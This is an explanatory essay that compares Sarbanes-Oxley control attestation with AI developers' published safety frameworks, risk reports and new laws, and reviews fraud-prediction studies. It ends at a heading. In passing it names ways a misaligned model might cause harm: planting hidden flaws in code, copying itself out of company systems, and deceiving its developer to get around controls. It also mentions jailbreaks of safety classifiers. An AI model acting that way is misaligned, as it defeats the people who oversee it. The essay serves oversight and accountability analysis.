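# Do attested safety controls at AI developers predict fewer failures?

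## What it means to attest that a control works

A control is a procedure or mechanism for preventing a stated kind of failure, or for catching it in time. Many companies, for example, require two people to sign any large payment, so that one dishonest or careless employee cannot send the money alone. An AI developer may run a classifier, a program that reads each request before the model answers it and blocks those that ask for help with making weapons. The classifier is a safeguard, meaning a control at an AI developer against misuse or theft of a model, or harmful behaviour by one.

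US public companies have had to report on their financial controls since the early 2000s, and accounting researchers have compared those reports with what later went wrong. AI developers now publish statements about their safeguards too, and laws increasingly require them to. To interpret any such statement, a reader first needs to know what "works" means in it.

The two-signature rule exists once the company has adopted it and printed two signature lines on the payment form. It is well designed if following it would stop improper payments. A rule that applies only above $50,000 has a design flaw if a clerk can split a $90,000 invoice into two payments of $45,000. The rule operates if people follow it. Even a well-designed rule fails to operate if a manager signs a stack of blank forms before going on holiday.

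The classifier exists once the developer has placed it between users and the model. Its design is good if, running as described, it would recognise the requests it is meant to catch, including reworded ones and ones in other languages. It operates if it was running, with the settings the developer had tested, on every product that gave people access to the model. An engineer who switches it off on one product to reduce delays does not change its design, but it no longer screens requests made through that product.

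Auditors call these two properties design effectiveness and operating effectiveness. The definitions come from *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing financial controls set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees American auditors. The standard ranks tests by how much evidence they ordinarily give. For the signature rule, the weakest test is asking the clerk whether two people sign. Watching a payment go through is better, inspecting the signed forms is better still, and repeating the check on a sample of payments is best. Asking alone is not enough to conclude that a control is effective. The auditor also has to test the control itself, even if no error has turned up, because the lack of detected errors does not show that the control works.

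An effective control can still fail, because two signers can collude or a senior manager can override them both. Under the same standard, good controls give only reasonable assurance, and a control can count as effective even if it has sometimes deviated from its design. A single failure after a favourable report therefore does not prove the report wrong, and any test of such reports has to use failure rates across many organisations.

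An attestation is a formal signed statement that controls work. It is an outside attestation when an independent examiner gives it. A company's own statement that its controls work is called management's assertion.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley system

American companies had a legal duty to keep financial controls long before they had to say much about them. Ge and McVay (2005), in *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, trace the duty to the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which in spite of its name applied to every company that files reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator. Yet a company outside banking had to disclose a significant control problem to the public only when it changed auditors. In the 1980s a commission on financial reporting recommended that every public company publish a management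 report on its controls. Nothing general came of that until 2001, when the accounting failures at Enron, WorldCom and other companies began, with restatements and bankruptcies that hurt thousands of shareholders and employees, as GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) recounts. (The GAO, or Government Accountability Office, is Congress's audit agency.)

The U.S. Congress responded with the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, which left the duty to maintain controls much as it was but added duties to assess the controls and publish the result.

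Section 302 of the Act requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to personally certify every annual and quarterly report. They certify that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially untrue statement, and that the accounts fairly present the company's condition. They also certify that they are responsible for the controls, evaluated them within the 90 days before the report, and have presented their conclusions. They must also have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious control problems and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls. Ge and McVay note that an officer who knowingly certifies a report that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to $5 million and up to 20 years in prison.

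Section 404(a) requires each annual report to contain management's assessment of whether the financial controls were effective at the end of the financial year. Section 404(b) requires the outside accounting firm that audits the company's accounts to attest to that assessment. In practice, the auditor tests the controls and gives its own opinion on them. The Act does not allow the attestation to be a separate engagement, so the same firm examines the accounts and the controls together.

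Section 404 covers only internal controls over financial reporting, which PCAOB's *A Layperson's Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)* distinguishes from controls over a company's operations and over its compliance with law. The two-signature rule falls under Section 404 only to the extent that a bad payment could be recorded incorrectly in the accounts. A listed AI developer's weapons classifier falls outside it unless the classifier somehow affects the accounts.

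Every public company must comply with Section 404(a), but many need no outside attestation. Section 404(b), which requires that attestation, has applied since 2004 to companies whose publicly held shares are worth $75 million or more. Congress permanently exempted smaller companies in 2010. In 2012 it also exempted "emerging growth companies", which must now have annual revenue below $1.235 billion and can keep that status for at most five years. In 2020 the SEC exempted companies with revenue under $100 million and publicly held shares worth less than $700 million.

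The exempt group may soon grow. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to require outside attestation only for "large accelerated filers", the top size class, and to exempt every newly public company for at least five years (law firm Cooley, *SEC proposes simplified filer status rules and expanded disclosure accommodations*, 2026). Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the proposal in its current form, estimates that about 81% of domestic companies could then go without outside attestation, including those already exempt. Investors in most public companies would then have only management's assertion about controls to read.

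### Grades of deficiency and the year-end rule

A misstatement is an error in the accounts or an omission from them, by mistake or by fraud, and it is material if it is large enough to matter to investors. The PCAOB standard grades control problems by what they could let through:

- A deficiency exists when the design or operation of a control does not allow staff, in the normal course of their work, to prevent or detect misstatements in time.
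- A significant deficiency is less severe than a material weakness but deserves the attention of the people who oversee the company's financial reporting.
- A material weakness is a deficiency, or several together, that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will go unprevented or undetected.

If one office forgets the required second signature on a few small purchases, that is a deficiency and probably no more. If a whole branch ignores the rule, but head office checks the branch's bank statements every month and would spot anything large, the auditor might call it a significant deficiency. If nobody checks and large sums pass through the branch, it is a material weakness, even if every payment so far has been proper, because the grade depends on what could happen.

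The auditor must give an adverse opinion if even one material weakness, the most severe grade of deficiency, exists at year-end. Less severe deficiencies don't change the published opinion. The auditor must report significant deficiencies to the audit committee in writing and lesser ones to management, but has no duty to search for either. A company can therefore have many known defects and still receive a clean report, one that finds its controls effective. The wording of the threshold for a material weakness has also changed. The PCAOB's 2004 standard used "more than a remote likelihood" of a material misstatement, while the current one uses "a reasonable possibility". Research on the first reports is based on the earlier wording.

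The opinion also applies only as of a single day. Suppose a branch stops collecting second signatures in March, and in July the company notices and installs software that will not release money without two approvals. If the software has run long enough by 31 December for the auditor to test it, the auditor can give an opinion on the controls without testing the old procedure. The report can therefore be clean even though the company had no working control for four months.

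Other records may still show some trace of the lapse. The auditor may have to examine the old procedure to decide how far to trust the year's accounts. The SEC requires management to evaluate any change during a quarter that materially affected the controls, and Section 302 requires officers to indicate in their reports whether they made significant changes, including corrective ones. A patient reader might be able to reconstruct the lapse from the quarterly reports. A researcher who looks only at the annual conclusions, as is tempting with thousands of companies, would miss it.

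The opinion also doesn't cover the future. Every auditor's report on controls must include a warning that the controls may become inadequate as conditions change, or that people may stop following them. The auditors who sign a clean report therefore expressly decline to vouch for it as a forecast. It may still be a good forecast, but we need data to establish that.

### Prediction, causation and cost

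Do organisations that say their controls work go on to have a lower failure rate than those that report weaknesses, and if so, how much lower?

Some invented figures show why "by how much" needs care. Let 1,000 companies issue clean reports, and let 20 of them later fail. Let another 100 issue adverse reports, and let 10 of those fail. The failure rates are 2% and 10%, so an adverse report goes with five times the risk. Yet 20 of the 30 failures came after a clean report. A reader who wants to know whether to worry about an adverse report should be impressed by these figures, and a reader who hoped that the reports would flag most failures beforehand should not. (A likelihood ratio is the usual way to turn such figures into a revised estimate of risk.)

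A study that includes only companies that failed cannot by itself show how often companies with clean control reports fail. Rice and Weber's *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* has this limitation. It covers companies that had corrected their published accounts and demonstrably had control weaknesses at the time of the error, and it examines the control reports that accompanied the original, wrong accounts. The advantage of this method is that it separates having a weakness from reporting one, while most research covers only the reporting.

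Timing can also make the comparison misleading. The GAO examined 100 corrections from 2022 and 2023, a sample it does not treat as representative, and found that 67 companies cited both ineffective controls and material weaknesses. Such an admission predicts an error only if the company made it before the error came out. The PCAOB standard lists the correction of a material misstatement among the signs of a material weakness, so companies have good reason to report a weakness after a correction.

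Whether attesting *causes* better controls is a separate question from whether it predicts fewer failures. Ge and McVay studied 261 companies that disclosed material weaknesses between August 2002 and November 2004 and found that they tended to be smaller, less profitable and more complex than others. If such companies also misstate their accounts more often, adverse reports will predict failure even if the reporting duty has never improved a control. Conversely, suppose the duty worked as Congress wanted, and every company fixed its controls before the year's end for fear of an adverse report. All the reports would then be clean, and a reader could not use them to tell one company from another.

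Judging whether attestation is worth its cost requires knowing both the cost and the size of any improvement. The cost is hard to establish because auditors rarely itemise attestation, and companies use the same staff and software for other purposes. The GAO's best indication is the rise in total audit fees in the year a company loses its exemption, which had a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the sample it analysed. A legislator deciding whether to require attestation needs to know its cost and whether it causes any improvement, but someone outside a company who is deciding how far to believe its statement only needs to know whether attestation predicts fewer failures.

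### What counts as failure

In finance, the failure is a material misstatement, which is fraud if it is deliberate. Researchers seldom observe either directly, so they count restatements and, for fraud, SEC cases. A restatement is a company's public correction of financial statements it has already issued. Both measures miss misstatements that nobody discovered. A company with weak controls and a careless auditor may be slow to find its own errors, so counting restatements could make it look safer than it is.

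The AI counterpart of a financial misstatement is less obvious. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes treating system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks, as the analogue of financial statements, and safety and security measures as the analogue of internal controls. Taken strictly, that would make an inaccurate system card the counterpart of a misstatement. But people outside the company mostly worry about events in the world, so it is more useful to say that an AI failure occurs when a safeguard does not stop what its developer claimed it would stop. For example, a classifier fails if a user gets weapons instructions that the developer said it would block. Bad medical advice from the same model may do serious harm, but it is not a failure of that classifier. If the classifier blocks a weapons request, it has succeeded, even if the developer later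 reports the attempt and bans the user.

Under this definition, a developer that claims little about its controls has few ways to fail, so failure rates can be compared fairly only between claims of similar scope.

Existing collections of AI incidents do not sort events in this way. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes a field that lacks a consistent way to define, categorise and report incidents. The index in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, adds together harms that happened, misuse that companies thwarted and harms that plaintiffs allege in court. The report calls the result very noisy. Using the index here would also be misleading, because a developer that catches and reports more misuse would seem to fail more often. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) draws 480 cases from the public AI Incident Database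 and presents them as a sample of visible failures, not a complete record. Many AI companies, including leading ones that have published a safety framework, have no system for tracing an incident back to what they wrote in their safety documents, according to research cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

A limited search of preprints and the web in December 2026 found no study that compares AI developers' statements about their safeguards with their later failures, though a longer search might find one. The closest work examines the statements themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the published safety policies of twelve developers on 65 criteria, but published documents could not show whether developers carry out their commitments, and the paper leaves that question to future work. Outside attestations would give researchers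 firmer evidence to test, but there are few so far. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes assurance at these companies as still largely confined to narrow technical domains.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how often developers change a commitment in the same policies without identifying the change in their own published account of the revision. Developers did not identify 64% of material changes by a strict standard, or 30% by a lenient one. These figures don't measure safeguard failures either, but they bear on whether anyone could measure them, because a researcher can't tell whether a safeguard failed to do what its developer claimed without first establishing what the developer was claiming at the time.

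## What AI developers state about their safeguards

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which make the most capable publicly available AI models, have each published a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and which safeguards it then applies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies commonly include conditions for halting development, some internal and external oversight, and a plan for revising the policy, but the details differ a good deal between companies.

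### Anthropic's policy and risk reports

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), by the research institute GovAI, reports that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause if dangerous capabilities arrived before adequate safeguards. A complete rewrite in February 2026 narrowed that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates the measures the company plans to take whatever its competitors do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. The company now promises to delay if it is clearly ahead of everyone else with a highly capable model and cannot yet argue strongly that the risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors can make that argument and it has not yet matched them.

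Anthropic says it made the change because a careful developer pausing while careless ones went ahead could leave the world less safe. The employee who led the rewrite conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the old policy was easy to read as a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The company can still choose to pause. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

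Anthropic words some of its remaining plans more firmly than others. It promises to maintain what it calls its ASL-3 protections against people with basic technical training who want help with chemical or biological weapons. These protections include classifiers "at least as robust as" the first ones it deployed, access controls, and rewards for people who report ways around the classifiers. By contrast, the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned improvements, are "not hard commitments", although Anthropic promises to grade its own progress on them.

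Every three to six months Anthropic also publishes a risk report, in which it argues that the remaining risk from its models is acceptable given its safeguards. The report describes the safeguards in place on a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. This resembles the year-end rule for financial controls, but Anthropic's policy, unlike Section 404, also requires each report to discuss noteworthy departures, even temporary ones, from the practices in the previous report. A company's annual control report can omit a lapse that was fixed before the end of the year, but Anthropic's next risk report should include a similar lapse in a safeguard if Anthropic discovers it and considers it noteworthy.

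Staff specialists draft the report and other employees criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve it. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, receive it afterwards. Their approval is required only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models would create much of the risk anyway.

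For the August 2026 report, Anthropic also had its model Claude review the assessment of misalignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions. Claude had access to internal messages and code. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) quotes Claude's review, which calls one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it alongside the text.

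Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a report only if two conditions both hold. First, a model covered by the report has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include such automation. Second, the public version of the report omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether the first condition holds, and its officers, board or trust decide whether the second does. The trust can also request a review at any time.

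That leaves the company with much discretion, as the August report shows. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR and the company therefore differ on one of the two facts that would make outside review compulsory. METR did its review under a separate arrangement that let Anthropic redact non-public information and let METR say that Anthropic had done so.

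Anthropic employees who suspect a breach of the policy can report it, anonymously if they wish, to more than one recipient. The company commits to investigating each report, protecting the person who made it and updating the board every quarter. If a breach is real and involves a material safety risk, the company must notify the board promptly, but it can choose whether to tell the public. About once a year, it commissions an outside check on whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it could confirm that the right people approved a risk report on time, but the policy does not require it to establish whether a classifier worked.

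Procedural checks can find lapses such as Anthropic's from 2024. The company's page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) lists where it fell short in the policy's first year. It finished one round of model evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and some evaluations lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. In the next version of the policy, it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. That may have been sensible, but two evaluations four months apart would comply with the second version but not the first.

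### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The second version of OpenAI's policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Its central promise is that OpenAI will not deploy models above a threshold until it has built safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal safety group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* (2025), OpenAI also planned to publish Safeguards Reports on how effective its measures were, and reserved the option to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protection.

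*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), a critique, calls it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". This question became pressing in September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra was the first to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that threshold can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

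Later that month, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), OpenAI argued that developers should not continue any large training run of this type without structured safety documents. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI calls that standard "an aspirational north star", so it does not yet claim to meet it.

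Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its third version of September 2025, uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no measures against it. Once a model reaches such a level, staff write a safety case for its safeguards, and a corporate governance body must find the case adequate before general release. The framework names no officer who must certify the result. If Google concludes that a model falls short of the level, it has to argue publicly only that the model does not need the safeguards, not that they work.

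### Four kinds of claim

A developer can claim that a safeguard exists, that it is well designed, that it worked in tests, or that it has worked in use. An auditor would call the second design effectiveness and the fourth operating effectiveness. The third falls between them because the developer chooses the test conditions, whereas an auditor who samples a year's payments sees what employees did on ordinary days.

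Developers most often state simply that a safeguard exists. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic writes that its generally released models "ship with safeguards", including classifiers. In a description of its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic says it exempts some users from the classifiers after vetting them by hand. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI lists sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running a model), blocking safeguards and monitoring. No individual signs such statements, which are in the present tense and usually give no start date or figure.

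An outsider can check that a public-facing safeguard exists by sending a forbidden request and seeing whether the model answers. For other safeguards, outsiders have to take the company's word. For eleven months, for example, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms its contractors used, and no user of the public product could have noticed.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) states that the company's new monitoring system is compulsory for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as its model Sol uses tools. OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier monitoring did not cover every run with tools. Because the new rule has a stated scope, an employee who knew of a single unmonitored run within it could show that the company had broken the rule.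 The same run would prove very little if OpenAI claimed only that it monitors its models.

In the August statement, OpenAI also writes that it designed its network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service is not enough for an attacker to reach the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI gives no figures to support this, but a single attack that succeeded this way would refute it.

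Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a design claim that is harder to refute, that "Threat modeling is sufficient". The company names eight routes by which a misaligned model might contribute to catastrophe, such as planting hidden flaws in code or copying itself out of the company's computers, and argues that covering them is enough. The claim applies to models as of 15 July 2026, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved the report.

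The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), finds the list of eight dangers useful and even necessary but rejects the conclusion. He argues that if a company prepares specifically for eight dangers, its success against them is poor evidence about a ninth. The eight would be a fair sample only if the company had not thought about them in advance. A company does have to prepare for specific dangers, which justifies having a list but does not show that the list is complete. An outsider could disprove the conclusion by finding a ninth route that the safeguards would miss, but without access to the company's systems, this would be hard to demonstrate before any harm occurred.

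In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building a method for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a safeguard) in its chemical and biological classifiers. The method had to match or exceed the combined findings of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting such prompts. Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with the bounties it ran on its biological classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete on 6 October, almost three months early.

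The period is clear, and the bounty hunters are a sensible benchmark. But the company judged the result itself, by whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate", and a second person might not reach the same judgment. The test also measured the search method. If the automated system finds more holes than the bounty hunters did, the company has a better way of finding holes, and its classifier may also have more holes than the company thought.

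Some of the most precise figures in the August risk report concern what the models can do. The CoBench test measures the share of solved problems from Anthropic's past work that a model can trace to their cause. Mowshowitz reports that the company's strongest internal model scored 62.8%, and that Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Outsiders cannot rerun the test, because the problems are internal, but they know what result would count against the company's position. A developer could make a similar claim about a safeguard by stating the share of attacks it blocked and a pass mark chosen beforehand.

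Evidence that a safeguard has worked in use is much scarcer. OpenAI's August statement includes figures, but they are two targets and a cost rather than results. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its system surfaces something concerning. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. To claim that the system has worked in use, OpenAI would have to state how often it met the targets over a given period, how many real problems the system caught and, as far as anyone could tell, how many it missed.

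The Next Web reports that after Anthropic discovered the gap in its classifiers, its staff searched conversations from a long period and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring about harm, but it isn't evidence that the safeguard worked, since the safeguard was off. Outsiders can't repeat the search because the conversations are private.

The discovery also led Anthropic to correct an earlier report. In February it had rated the risk "very low", and in August it wrote that the rating should have been "low". This is about as close as the field has come to a restatement, and the company deserves some credit for publishing it. However, no published boundary separates "very low" from "low" or "low" from "medium". For the separate risk of misalignment, Anthropic also chose "low" in August, while writing that its arguments probably still supported "very low". Mowshowitz read the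 same arguments and leans towards "medium", and neither can show the other to be wrong because they have no agreed scale.

### What the law requires

Governments have begun to attach legal duties to these statements. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, applies to developers of models that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risk and outside evaluators' role in it, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

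The law lets the developer decide most of what the framework contains. It "holds AI developers legally accountable to their own commitments", according to the advocacy group ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). A company that writes fewer or vaguer commitments therefore faces less legal risk.

A commitment that appears only in a developer's voluntary policy may be harder to enforce, because the duty to comply applies to the framework that the developer publishes under the law. OpenAI has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework (2026) to explain how its practices align with the Californian and European rules, while keeping its Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to its page on voluntary commitments (2026).

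SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

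Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The first three definitions depend on harm that has already happened. A classifier that stayed off for a year without anyone getting hurt would meet none of the four definitions. A similar gap in a company's payment controls could count as a material weakness, because that rating depends on what could happen.

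A developer also breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages that risk, or its compliance with its own framework. The law excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the company, whereas an officer who knowingly certifies a bad financial report can go to prison.

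*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an arrangement in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies gain the power to verify what the companies claim. ARI objects that California's law contains no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) likewise finds no requirement for an independent audit. SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required one every year, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

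ARI has the stronger argument on claims about safeguards in use. California can check that a framework exists and that a company published its reports on time. It can also compare a company's public statements with its incident reports, its summaries of internal risk and its employees' accounts. But officials need someone inside the company to tell them whether a classifier was running on a particular day. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California must still strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. They treat the amount of detail a framework must contain as something the state has yet to decide.

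SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to the same report. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that states and countries still disagree on key definitions and on which developers to cover, which matters for anyone trying to count failures.

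The European Union lets officials demand more. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which all three companies have signed, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the binding AI Act. Signatories write a safety and security framework and give the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a report on each of their most capable models before release. The public may see only a summary. Deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, within five days, even if nobody has been injured.

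Under the AI Act, the Commission can request documents from a developer and evaluate its models. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incorrect or misleading answers to its requests. These powers have applied since August 2026. Officials could use them to test a developer's claims about the design of its safeguards, but evaluating a model today would show little about which safeguards were running months earlier.

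### Safeguard statements beside a Section 404 report

Anthropic will soon publish both types of statement. It first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*), so Section 404 will apply to its financial controls after the grace period for new public companies. If the SEC adopts its May 2026 proposal, Anthropic could go at least five years without an outside attestation of those controls.

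The table compares the two types of statement. The left column describes a company that still needs an outside attestation, and includes the personal certifications that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires of officers.

| Feature | Section 404 report | AI developers' safeguard statements, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Common standard | One legal duty and one set of definitions for all companies; auditors follow AS 2201 | Each developer writes its own framework; the EU Code gives its signatories a common outline |
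| Date or period | The last day of the financial year | Anthropic: a coverage date up to 30 days before publication, plus noteworthy departures since the last report. OpenAI's August statement: mostly current practice, with no fixed reporting period |
| Named signatory | Chief executive and chief financial officer; the audit firm signs its own opinion | Anthropic: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk report. OpenAI: company leadership decides. Google DeepMind: a corporate governance body decides |
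| Severity grades | Deficiency, significant deficiency, material weakness; one material weakness means an adverse report | No shared grades for defects in safeguards; Anthropic rates overall risk in words such as "low", without published boundaries |
| Outside opinion | Required every year | Anthropic: compulsory only for a highly capable model with a heavily redacted report, or at the trust's request. California: not required. EU Code: outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
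| Penalty for a false statement | For an officer who knowingly certifies a bad report, up to $1 million and 10 years in prison; if the certification is wilful, up to $5 million and 20 years | California: up to $1 million per violation, for the company, with an exemption for reasonable statements in good faith. EU: up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for misleading answers to official requests |

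## The case that control reports warn of failure

The strongest defenders of Section 404 reports say that an auditor's verdict on a company's controls is also a useful forecast. The best evidence for this is in *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (Donelson, Ege and McInnis, 2015), a working paper later published in a journal in 2017. The paper concludes that investors should treat an auditor's adverse report as a "red flag", and it describes Section 404(b), which requires the auditor's attestation, as a potential "early warning system for future fraud revelation".

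Accountants had good reason to doubt this, since senior managers can override controls. Donelson and colleagues quote a fraud specialist at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, who said in 2006 that controls "have little to no effect against collusion", and that most significant accounting frauds involve collusion. Some sceptics even argued that a crooked chief executive would favour strong controls, because they would stop junior staff from stealing the proceeds, according to the American Accounting Association's *Much criticized though it has been, this financial rule provides early warning* (2017). Regulators who believed that controls deter fraud by senior managers had not explained how.

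### Fraud after adverse reports

Donelson and colleagues collected auditors' opinions on controls for financial years ending between November 2004 and December 2007. Their sample covered 14,093 firm-years (one company in one year), and auditors reported at least one material weakness in 1,488 of them. They then looked for frauds that were revealed in the three years after each report.

They counted a case as fraud if shareholders sued over deliberate misstatements in the accounts and the company settled, or if the SEC or the Justice Department brought an enforcement action alleging intent. This gave them 127 cases, 115 of which named the chief executive or the chief financial officer. A company may settle a lawsuit without having done wrong, but the main results held when they dropped the cases based only on a lawsuit. Donelson and other co-authors used cases from 1998 to 2014 in *Measuring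 Accounting Fraud and Irregularities Using Public and Private Enforcement* (2021) and concluded that settled class actions are a valid proxy for fraud.

Companies with weak controls also differ from others in ways that could lead to more fraud whatever their controls. *Determinants of weaknesses in internal control over financial reporting* (Doyle, Ge and McVay, 2007) found that 779 companies that disclosed material weaknesses tended to be younger and financially weaker than others, and were often growing fast or restructuring. A fair comparison needs otherwise similar companies that disclosed no material weaknesses.

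Donelson and colleagues used ten characteristics, including size, recent losses, sales growth and bankruptcy risk, to estimate how likely each company was to report a material weakness. They paired each firm-year that had a reported weakness with one from the same year that had almost the same estimated likelihood but no reported weakness. The discovery of a fraud followed 35 of the 1,406 firm-years with a reported weakness (2.49%) and 13 of the 1,406 without one (0.92%), so fraud came to light about 2.7 times as often after a reported weakness.

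That ratio may be somewhat too high for practical use. The comparison group includes only companies that never reported a material weakness in any year of the sample, but an investor reading one clean report cannot know whether the next will be clean. The ten characteristics also leave out company age, although Doyle and colleagues found that companies with weaknesses tend to be younger. An investor who only wants a forecast can still use the report even if age explains part of the link.

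In a regression on all 14,093 firm-years that held other characteristics constant, a company with a material weakness was 1.24 percentage points more likely to have a fraud come to light within three years. That increase is about 78% of the average rate of 1.60%. The regression estimated that a weakness multiplies the odds by about 1.9, but the standard error is large enough that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.9. We can therefore be fairly confident that adverse reports go with more fraud, though the size of the increase is much less certain.

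A single fraud can follow up to three annual reports, and the 1.60% rate includes it each time. Counting each fraud only once raised the estimate slightly, to about 2.1 times the odds. The link also remained after adding other known predictors of fraud and lawsuits, such as the company's industry, its share returns and how heavily its shares traded, with an increase in risk of between 1.06 and 1.18 percentage points. An investor who already follows the accounts and the share price would therefore still learn something from the auditor's report.

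Even so, most companies with adverse reports had no known fraud. In Brooks's article *Sarbanes-Oxley Is a Warning System for Fraud*, McInnis compares the result to medical studies in which eating red meat doubles the risk of a certain cancer but the overall risk stays low. Donelson says in the same article that a reported weakness raises the risk "that the CEO is cooking the books", but that the risk is still small.

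The study found 127 fraud cases in all, including those that followed clean reports, and only 36 of them followed an adverse report. But a press release from the American Accounting Association, which publishes the journal, stated that 127 of some 1,500 adverse reports, about 8.5%, preceded legal actions that revealed fraud. That overstates the share more than threefold, although the correct count appears a few paragraphs earlier in the same release. The New York Times made the same mistake in a passage that Scofield (2017) quotes in *Sarbanes-Oxley Internal Controls Provisions Forecast Accounting Fraud*, and so did the magazine CFO. Accounting Today's *Internal control weaknesses correlate with financial fraud* gave the correct count.

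The defenders' best argument also rests on the correct count. Ege concedes in the press release that adverse reports "portend revelations of fraud only infrequently", but he thinks legislators should take notice because they preceded almost 30% of the frauds that came to light. That is a substantial share for one line in an annual report. It should not be compared directly with the roughly 11% of reports that were adverse, however, because when three reports precede a fraud, any of the three could be adverse.

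### Could the reports merely follow the bad news?

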